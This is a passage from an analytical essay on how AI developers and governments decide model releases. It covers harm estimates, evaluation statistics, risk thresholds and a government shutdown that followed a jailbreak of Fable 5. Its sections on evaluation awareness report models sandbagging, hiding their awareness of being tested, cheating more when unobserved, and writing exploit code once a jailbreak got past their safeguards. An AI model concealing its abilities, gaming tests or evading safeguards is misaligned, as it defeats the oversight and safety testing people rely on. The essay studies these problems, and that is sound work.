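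For each type of attack, the estimate multiplies the number of attempts that AI adds by the success rate and the harm from each success. For example, it assumes that there are 50,000 attempts a year to take over a large company's network and demand a ransom, and that AI adds 10%, or 5,000. The success rate is 60% because Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in six of ten attempts. Each success costs $4 million, so the added harm is $12 billion a year. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through an API.

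They then apply an exposure multiplier for the release condition. For vetted access, the multiplier depends on the attacker. They set it at 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

The last column of the table uses the same multipliers for a model that never completes the simulated attack. Anterola and colleagues estimate this model's total under public access at $49.9 billion.

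| Release condition | Exposure multiplier | Added harm per year, Mythos Preview level | Added harm per year, no completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $99.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion | $49.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $29.4 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.15 billion |
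| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a limit on acceptable harm. Vetted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of the public level to keep harm under that limit. The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which counts that much damage from a single incident as a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues apply it to a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, so they present it only as a rough reference point.

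Anterola and colleagues assumed both the exposure multipliers and the division of the $500 billion among types of attack. Replacing the multipliers with measurements would require data on how often impostors pass identity checks, how often jailbreaks succeed, and how well companies protect accounts and weights. The table therefore does not show that any company's vetting is good enough. Anterola and colleagues describe the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check.

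They are more confident that public access without effective safeguards would cause over $1 billion in added harm, and this holds under quite different inputs. At the bottom of the confidence interval for current cybercrime, the added harm is still $13.6 billion. The model also leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders. If that help cancelled out all the extra low-skilled crime, $18.25 billion in added harm would remain.

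In this model, the capability test result barely affects the choice of release condition. It changes the required exposure only from 1.5% of the public level to 2%. An AI model that completed none of the simulated attacks would still cause far more than $1 billion of harm through a public API, and vetted access would be acceptable for both AI models. This is because phishing, email fraud and other common crimes account for $49.65 billion of the total, and the simulated attack on a corporate network does not test for them.

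The score could determine which response is acceptable if vetting worked less well than assumed. Under the paper's multipliers, a model at the level of Mythos Preview reaches $1 billion if vetted access lets through about 3.2 times as much harm as assumed, while the weaker model reaches it at about 6.5 times. Between those figures, vetted access would be acceptable for the weaker model but not for the stronger one. A developer that accepted these estimates would therefore learn more from testing its safeguards, or from studying how much AI helps ordinary fraudsters, than from repeating the network attack.

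The assumption about safety filters looks pessimistic next to the results for Fable 5. A multiplier of around a half means that filters stop only about half of the harm, but Fable 5's classifiers reduced its scores on two hacking tests to zero. Those scores don't directly measure harm, though. Criminals will keep looking for jailbreaks, classifiers may let through a request for a convincing phishing email because it looks innocent, and users still get help from the weaker model when a request is blocked. Nobody has measured how much these gaps matter in practice.

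The model also leaves out what users lose under each condition. It estimates that moving from a public API to vetted access prevents about $67.6 billion of harm a year, but a developer also needs to know the loss to users to find its threshold probability. Anterola and colleagues do not intend their calculation to settle release decisions. They also propose a separate trigger that does not depend on the dollar figures, under which every company would strengthen its safeguards once an AI model could complete the simulated attack. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have met that condition.

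### Government restrictions

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

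The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the method had not exposed any ability unique to its new models.

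Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the administration let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as Bove also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

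Whether a different test result would have prevented the shutdown depends on why the government acted. If it was worried about the jailbreak, a quick comparison with weaker models might have prevented the order. But an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which could take a few weeks. If that was the reason, no finding about Fable 5's safeguards would have prevented the shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the decision was arbitrary because it did not rest on formal testing or an agreed threshold. The detailed account of the jailbreak comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down.

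The government could have taken the finer-grained step of giving Anthropic a deadline to block the method, which the company did within three weeks anyway. The shutdown was at least reversible, so it cut off access to the model for nineteen days rather than permanently.

Two weeks after the order, the government handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more gradually. At the government's request, OpenAI began by previewing the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration completed a voluntary framework for advanced models in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers. They therefore cannot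 tell which evaluation results, if any, would lead the government to delay a release.

Trump's AI framework leaves out open models, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It also relies on developers' cooperation, which the government cannot expect from Chinese companies. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), export controls can still reduce the risks of these models at certain points. However, the developer loses control of a model as soon as it publishes the weights.

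## How precise an evaluation must be to choose between responses

Developers now have several options for releasing a model, but to choose between two similar options, they need a test result strong enough to favour one over the other. How strong it must be depends on how dangerous they thought the model was before the test and on where the threshold between the two options lies.

### Likelihood ratios and neighbouring options

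In the release example, a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 3.9, its likelihood ratio, and a pass multiplies them by 0.47. With safeguards as a third option, the developer should release the model without safeguards if the probability of danger is below 2.5% (odds of 1 to 39) and withhold it if the probability is above 40% (odds of 2 to 3). From a prior of 10% (odds of 1 to 9), a result needs a likelihood ratio of at least 6 to justify withholding the model, or at most 0.23 to justify dropping the safeguards. Neither of the evaluation's results is strong enough to change the decision, which is why the evaluation was worth nothing at this prior.

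Running the same evaluation twice would be enough if the errors in the two runs are independent. Two flags would raise the probability of danger to 62%, and the developer would withhold the model, while two passes would lower it to 2.4%, and the developer would drop the safeguards. The two runs together would be worth about 0.3 units per model, whereas a single run is worth zero. A single run of the more accurate version, which catches 90% of dangerous models with 200 flags per 1,000, has likelihood ratios of 7.4 and 0.11 and is worth a full unit.

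With more options in between, a weaker result could change the choice, but, as with the continuous range of restrictions, it would gain little.

### How many prompts a clean result needs

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong a reassuring result must be. In the simplest red-team evaluation, testers send a model a fixed list of adversarial prompts and count the harmful answers. Let L be the loss ratio, the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. The developer should deploy only if the odds of danger after the test are at most 1/L. A clean result, with no harmful answers, therefore has to have a likelihood ratio of at most

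1 / (L × prior odds)

If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, a pass's likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower to justify deployment. In the release example, an unsafe deployment is 9 times as bad as a delay (L = 90/10). With a prior of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the ratio must be 4/9 or lower, about 0.44. A pass on the original evaluation has a ratio of 0.47, which is slightly too high.

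To turn this ratio into a number of prompts, Kaur compares a risky model, which answers harmfully at a rate p, with an acceptable model that does so half as often. The likelihood ratio of n clean answers is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The table gives the number of prompts needed for three strengths of evidence.

| Harm rate of the risky model | To halve the odds of danger | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
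|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The last column applies when the loss ratio is 100 and the prior odds are even. A developer worried about a harm rate of 1 in 100 needs 915 clean answers, and one worried about 1 in 10,000 needs 92,097. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench.

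The number of prompts needed depends much more on the harm rate than on the costs. Making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the number by ten, whereas making an unsafe deployment ten times as costly raises it only by half, from 915 to 1,372 at a harm rate of 1 in 100. Developers who disagree widely about costs could therefore roughly agree on test size, but only if they assume the same harm rate. Kaur assumes the harm rates because published estimates are sparse. The number of prompts also depends on the choice to compare with a model that is half as harmful. If the acceptable model never answered harmfully, about half as many prompts would be enough.

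### The evidential ceiling

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds of danger within a fixed testing budget. For a clean result on a list of prompts, the number of prompts and the harm rate set the ceiling, and rescoring or aggregating the results later cannot raise it. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the risky model's harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that developers rely on other evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below this limit, only that current evidence doesn't rule it out.

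When the harm rate of concern is very low, a harmful answer shifts the odds of danger much more than a clean result does. Suppose a developer runs 520 prompts and worries about a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. A clean result lowers the odds of danger by only about 0.3%, while a single harmful answer almost doubles them. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the developer would expect about five harmful answers from a risky model, so a clean result is strong evidence of safety, and even a single harmful answer is mildly reassuring.

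A success can also settle whether the model can do something at all. If testers reproduce a dangerous output with a method that has a 1% false positive rate, the odds that the model has the ability rise by a factor of about 100. A failure to produce a rare output barely changes those odds, no matter how many prompts the testers send.

### Why discrimination matters more than the number of prompts

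Testers can learn more from each test by using a procedure that succeeds much more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones. Kaur gives the illustrative case of an expert attack campaign that draws harmful behaviour out of 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, testers using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much.

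The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models as well as risky ones. Suppose another campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models but also against 85% of acceptable ones. Five independent failures of this campaign are slightly weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the previous campaign. Reports that give only the share of attacks that succeeded therefore leave out a figure readers need, the success rate against acceptable models.

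To measure how often a procedure catches dangerous models, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Without that figure, nobody can say how reassuring it is when a test finds no dangerous capability.

An evaluation's precision also depends on its number of independent trials, which can be smaller than its number of prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one to the previous answer, has run one trial. Benchmarks often include groups of paraphrased prompts, which tend to succeed or fail together. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts.

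### What ten attempts at a cyberattack can settle

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview only ten attempts each at The Last Ones, its simulated network attack. The table gives the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for each result that Anterola and colleagues list. The interval contains the true completion rates that are compatible with the result. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a result at least as high as the one observed would have a 2.5% probability, and if it were at the upper limit, a result at least as low would have the same probability.

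| Model | Complete attacks | Exact 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview overlap between 26% and 56%. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, but Fisher's exact test, which compares the models directly, is also inconclusive. If the models had the same completion rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time.

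These data can support a rule that adds safeguards once a model can complete the attack at all, because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both did. They are much weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 can't complete it. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts in 60% of ten-attempt tests, and testers would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success.

The data can't reliably support a rule based on how often a model succeeds. Suppose a developer would offer a model to the public with safeguards if its completion rate were below 50%, and only to vetted users if it were above. Both intervals include 50%, so the results alone do not justify the different treatment the two models received. With 30 attempts each and the same proportions, the intervals would no longer overlap, but Mythos Preview's would still run from 41% to 77%. Even with 60 successes in 100 attempts, the interval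 would still barely include 50%.

A developer can act before a result is statistically significant, and ten attempts are informative when the possible success rates are far apart. If the only plausible rates were 20% and 60%, six successes in ten attempts would multiply the odds of the higher rate by 46. If they were 20% and 30%, two successes would favour the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3.

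Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that requires the lower limit of the interval to be above zero, so that the decision doesn't depend on "a single noisy draw". But a single success always puts the lower limit above zero, so the decision can still depend on one draw. Requiring a lower limit above 5% would be stricter. Three successes in ten would meet that requirement, with a lower limit of 6.7%, but two would not.

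GPT-5.5 has had both results. In April 2026, AISI reported two completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and three in ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's later report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives three completions for GPT-5.5 and six for a newer version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 would therefore have met the stricter rule in one report and failed it in the other. There is separate evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was ahead, because it was the first model to complete another simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

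More attempts would narrow the intervals, but the completion rate would still not be a forecast of harm, because the simulated networks are small and undefended and the attacker starts with access to them.

### How the token budget changes the result

AI models process text in short units called tokens, and evaluators usually cap the number a model can use on each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that such caps can hide what a model can do. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI has tried budgets of up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably improve with more.

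Many short attempts can therefore give a precise but badly misleading estimate. With a billion tokens, an evaluator could make ten attempts of 100 million tokens each or a hundred of 10 million. On AISI's evidence, all hundred short attempts would fail, giving a 95% interval for the completion rate of zero to under 4%, even for a model that succeeds in six out of ten long attempts.

AISI found a similar effect on shorter cyber tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones, so a fixed cap also makes progress look slower than it is. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving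 within its usual budget.

METR (2026) suggests that the raw score is good enough if spending more barely changes it, and that otherwise the measure must account for spending. Anterola and colleagues likewise include a fixed budget of 100 million tokens in their proposed trigger. A fixed budget makes models comparable, but a criminal group or a state can exceed it. As tokens become cheaper, more attackers can afford larger budgets, so an old result becomes less reassuring even if the model hasn't changed.

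### A model of detection rates

If a score is still rising when the evaluation stops, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, gave an early mathematical treatment of evaluations as lower bounds. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that a test for a danger beyond the model's true level always fails. The estimate of danger is the highest level that any test detects. A function r(y), the test sensitivity, describes how well the available tests detect danger at level y. If the true level is T, the probability that the estimate is no higher than y is

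exp(− ∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to T

If the sensitivity r is constant, the chance of missing that a model has crossed a threshold is exp(−r × d), where d is how far the model has passed it. With a sensitivity of 0.5 per unit of danger, evaluators would miss a model one unit past the threshold 61% of the time, and would have a 95% chance of noticing only once it was six units past. With a sensitivity of 2, they would miss it 14% of the time at one unit and have a 95% chance of noticing at one and a half. The estimate is also below the true level by about 1/r on average, which is two units in the first case and half a unit in the second.

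Weak testing therefore gives a developer choosing a response too low an estimate of danger and a late warning. Bova and colleagues attribute both problems partly to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and partly to competition between laboratories. They recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

The model leaves out false alarms and costs, which Kaur's likelihood ratios take into account. AISI's budget experiments show how large the shortfall can be in practice. AISI's narrow cyber suite is not sensitive enough to distinguish Mythos Preview from a much stronger hacker. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks estimated at eight hours or more on every attempt, even with only 2.5 million tokens. A developer choosing between two responses needs tests whose difficulty is close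 to the threshold between them, and thousands of easier tasks would not replace those tests.

### When models know they are being tested

A larger budget doesn't help if a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can look for signs of it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

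According to the Chinese-language summary in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

Models can often detect that they are being tested, but they seldom disclose it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Recognising a test can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included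 a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

That experiment measured cheating, and it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 hides dangerous abilities. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes the results of the main safety tests. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that this awareness had shaped a choice. But the company offered little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

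Even a small chance that a model hides its ability limits how much clean results can show. If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would recognise a test and conceal its ability in every trial, clean results can reduce the odds of danger by at most a factor of ten, however many there are. A developer with a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds needs a factor of 100, so it would have to be confident that the chance of concealment was below 1%. Running more trials would not provide that confidence, because the concealment would affect every trial.

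A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, however it behaves at other times. Testers still have to check that the success is genuine, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Under-elicitation, the failure to draw out everything a model can do, makes negative results less reliable but doesn't undermine positive ones, whether the cause is a small token budget or deliberate concealment. Evaluations are therefore better at justifying a stricter response than a looser one, which makes them less useful to developers that already apply safeguards as standard.

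### When a rough result is enough

Someone might reply that a coarse evaluation is enough when the response options are coarse. If the options are far apart, a developer needs only a rough estimate of how dangerous a model is, so the width of the intervals hardly matters.

A rough evaluation result is good enough when one response is best by a wide margin. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model like Mythos Preview would add $12 billion a year of harm through ransom attacks on large companies, based on its 60% completion rate. Across the whole interval for that rate, 26% to 88%, the harm ranges from about $5 billion to $18 billion. Even the lowest figure is far above the $1 billion limit, so a company that accepted the estimate would not need more attempts to rule out unrestricted public access. However, in the same estimate, harm from other crimes would exceed the limit even if the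 model never completed the attack, so the developer may not need a result at all.

The reply is also right that very fine options are wasted on a rough measurement. Consider again a developer that chooses a restriction on a scale from 0 to 1 and loses the square of the mismatch with the true danger. Suppose an evaluation estimates the danger with a standard error of 0.15, about what ten attempts give for a completion rate of 60%. Measurement error alone then costs an average of 0.0225. With evenly spaced restriction levels, rounding the estimate to the nearest level adds about a twelfth of the squared spacing:

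| Number of levels | Average loss from rounding | Average loss from measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.0225 |
| 11 | 0.001 | 0.0225 |

Going from three levels to five saves about 0.016, but going from five to 11 saves only another 0.004. Running four times as many attempts would halve the standard error and save 0.017. A developer with five levels should therefore improve its measurements before adding more levels, unless new levels are much cheaper.

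Even when the options are coarse, a rough evaluation is enough only if its result falls clearly on one side of the threshold, and two successes in ten is not clearly below a threshold of 50%. The difficulty is greatest for rare and severe harms. Kaur's developer has only two options, to deploy or to delay, and still needs 92,097 clean answers at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. That number rises if an unsafe deployment would be worse, which widens the gap between the options. Unless the developer can find a more discriminating test than a list of prompts, it has to rely largely on its prior odds and its view of how bad each mistake would be.

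## Whose probabilities and whose costs set the threshold for an AI release

If a developer relies on its own prior odds and its own view of how bad each mistake would be, other people may dispute both. Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by factors of a hundred or more, and most of the harm would fall on people who have no say in the release.

### How far clinical methods carry over

The rule that an estimate matters only if it crosses a threshold applies to any choice between two kinds of mistake, including whether to do a biopsy or release an AI model. Net benefit is harder to apply to AI, because calculating it requires counting true and false positives. Clinical researchers count them among patients whose outcomes they have observed, such as those in the GUSTO-I heart-attack trial. AI companies make only a few major releases a year, and nobody has yet linked any of them to a catastrophe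 on the scale that safety frameworks address.

A record of releases without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare harms. If 100 comparable releases cause no catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the risk per release is about 3%. That would reassure a developer with a risk threshold of 10%, but a developer with a threshold of 1% would need about 300 such releases. The releases are also not fully comparable, since new models tend to be more capable than old ones.

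A developer that withholds a model also never finds out whether releasing it would have caused harm. If it releases the model with safeguards and nothing goes wrong, it can't tell whether the model was safe anyway or the safeguards worked. Doctors have a milder version of this problem. Treating high-risk patients prevents some of the predicted deaths, so the predictions look too high. But doctors can compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, while a developer can't see how the same release would have gone without safeguards.

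Clinical methods should work better for common harms than for catastrophes. Fraud and ransom attacks happen often enough for researchers to compare losses before and after a release, though other causes would be hard to rule out. For catastrophes, developers and governments have to rely on judgement, and people disagree about whether it helps to express that judgement as a probability.

### The case against risk probabilities

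The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they write that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

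Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, the median was 0.38% and a quarter of the estimates were close to zero.

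A good track record can't show whose estimate of a rare risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Showing that the other is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and a trillion with another. Someone could therefore exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold without damaging their record.

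Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They believe a government that limits people's freedom must be able to explain why, and that a guess doesn't count as an explanation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave an example of the kind of number they distrust. In September 2026, he personally estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

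These arguments are strongest for extinction and for government restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. A government that allows a release without stating a probability is still acting as if the risk were below its threshold. A range from 0.25% to 12% is precise enough if the threshold is 20%, but not if it is 1%.

By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had moved from criticising the numbers to proposing a standard for government action. In a May essay, they argue that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people other than those who would cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The US order that shut down Fable 5 three weeks later did at least the first two. Kapoor and Narayanan are less worried about voluntary evaluations before release, which they think could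 give defenders time to prepare.

### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) want companies to define risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. But they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a company to decide releases by comparing them with such a limit.

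Koessler et al. recommend using the risk limit to set capability thresholds instead. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, map the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and then estimate the capability level at which risk would exceed the limit. Its release decisions would depend mainly on whether a model had reached that level, which is easier to test. The uncertain estimate still affects the decision, but the company makes the estimate before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. Koessler et al. warn that companies would still have an incentive to produce low estimates, and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

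Setting the limit is difficult even when the probabilities are known. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. A company also has to choose a baseline against which to measure the harm its release adds. If rival models already give attackers the same help, one more release adds little harm, but every company could use that argument to justify its own release.

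Current practice resembles part of this proposal. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies still rely on capability thresholds but apply them inconsistently. Some treat crossing a threshold as a reason not to release a model, while others respond with specified safeguards. Companies also often omit the safety margin for testing errors that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. In US aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

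### The case for explicit risk models

Capability thresholds set without an estimate of risk may be much stricter for one danger than for another. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore propose estimating the harm directly. Their method starts with a scenario that specifies the attacker, the target and the type of attack. It multiplies the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage, like the expected-harm model that Anterola and colleagues used for Mythos Preview, but it estimates the chance of success separately for each step of the attack. Experts estimate these quantities first for attackers without AI and then for attackers using an AI model with a given benchmark score. A computer simulation combines the estimates into a range of possible losses.

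*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a study that linked benchmark scores to risk. Researchers showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve, then asked them how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack.

Murray and colleagues see several advantages in using numbers. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and damage does not increase, the model clearly needs revision, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. A numerical model can also show which uncertain quantity matters most, and therefore which evaluation would be most informative. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate most such models.

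Splitting an estimate into ten smaller guesses makes some of it easier to check, although Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the split doesn't turn a guess into knowledge. Researchers can test whether AI helps people write malware, but they can't run repeated trials to measure how often civilisation collapses within a decade. Splitting the estimate also shows where two people disagree.

As of April 2026, risk modelling was still at an early stage for AI compared with other dangerous industries, according to Ziosi and colleagues. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method of Murray and colleagues to nine cyber scenarios. The EU code asks companies for risk estimates but accepts a word such as "moderate" in place of a probability, so a company can comply without producing a number to compare with a threshold.

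### What experts forecast for biological risk

A study by the Forecasting Research Institute shows what explicit forecasts can offer. In 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain capabilities, and if society adopted certain safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

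| Condition | Probability of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would keep the weights of their leading models private and protect those models against jailbreaks, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points. If such an epidemic did $1 trillion of damage, the reduction would be worth $8.5 billion a year, so the measures would be worthwhile if they cost less than that. The forecast doesn't separate the effect of the AI safeguards from that of the screening, so a developer can't use it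 to decide how much to spend on its own part.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. If the experts meant their conditional forecasts literally, this single result should have raised their estimate of the risk to 1.5%.

In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, made the worst predictions, with a median of 40% compared with the superforecasters' 16%, although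 the groups were small.

After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what people would forecast if a future trial found much more success. The median was 1.3% if half of the participants completed the tasks, compared with 0.3% if only 5% did.

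The choice of forecaster therefore matters more than the trial's result. Raising the trial's success rate from 5% to 50% multiplies the median forecast by about four, but before the forecasters saw the results, the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A decision-maker with a threshold of 0.5% might withhold a model based on one forecaster's estimate and release it based on another's, whatever the trial found. The range narrowed considerably once the forecasters had seen the results and one another's predictions, so evidence can reduce this kind of disagreement.

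Experience will do little to show who is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would lower the odds favoring the second forecaster over the first by only 11%. Lowering them tenfold would take about 190 years without an epidemic.

### When other people bear most of the harm

People who agree on the probability of harm can still have different thresholds, because they bear different losses. In the release example, releasing a dangerous model causes 100 units of harm and withholding any model causes a loss of 10 units, and so far the developer has borne all of both. Suppose instead that it bears only 20% of the harm, for instance through lawsuits and lost business, but still bears the whole loss from withholding. The developer now loses 20 units if it releases a dangerous model, so its threshold rises from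 10% to 50%.

The evaluation moves the probability of danger from 10% to either 5% or 30%. Neither is above 50%, so the developer releases the model whatever the result. Society, including the developer, expects to lose 10 units with or without the evaluation.

Now let the developer add safeguards that cost two units and remove 80% of the harm. If p is the probability of danger, its own expected losses are:

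- Release: 20p
- Release with safeguards: 2 + 4p
- Withhold: 10

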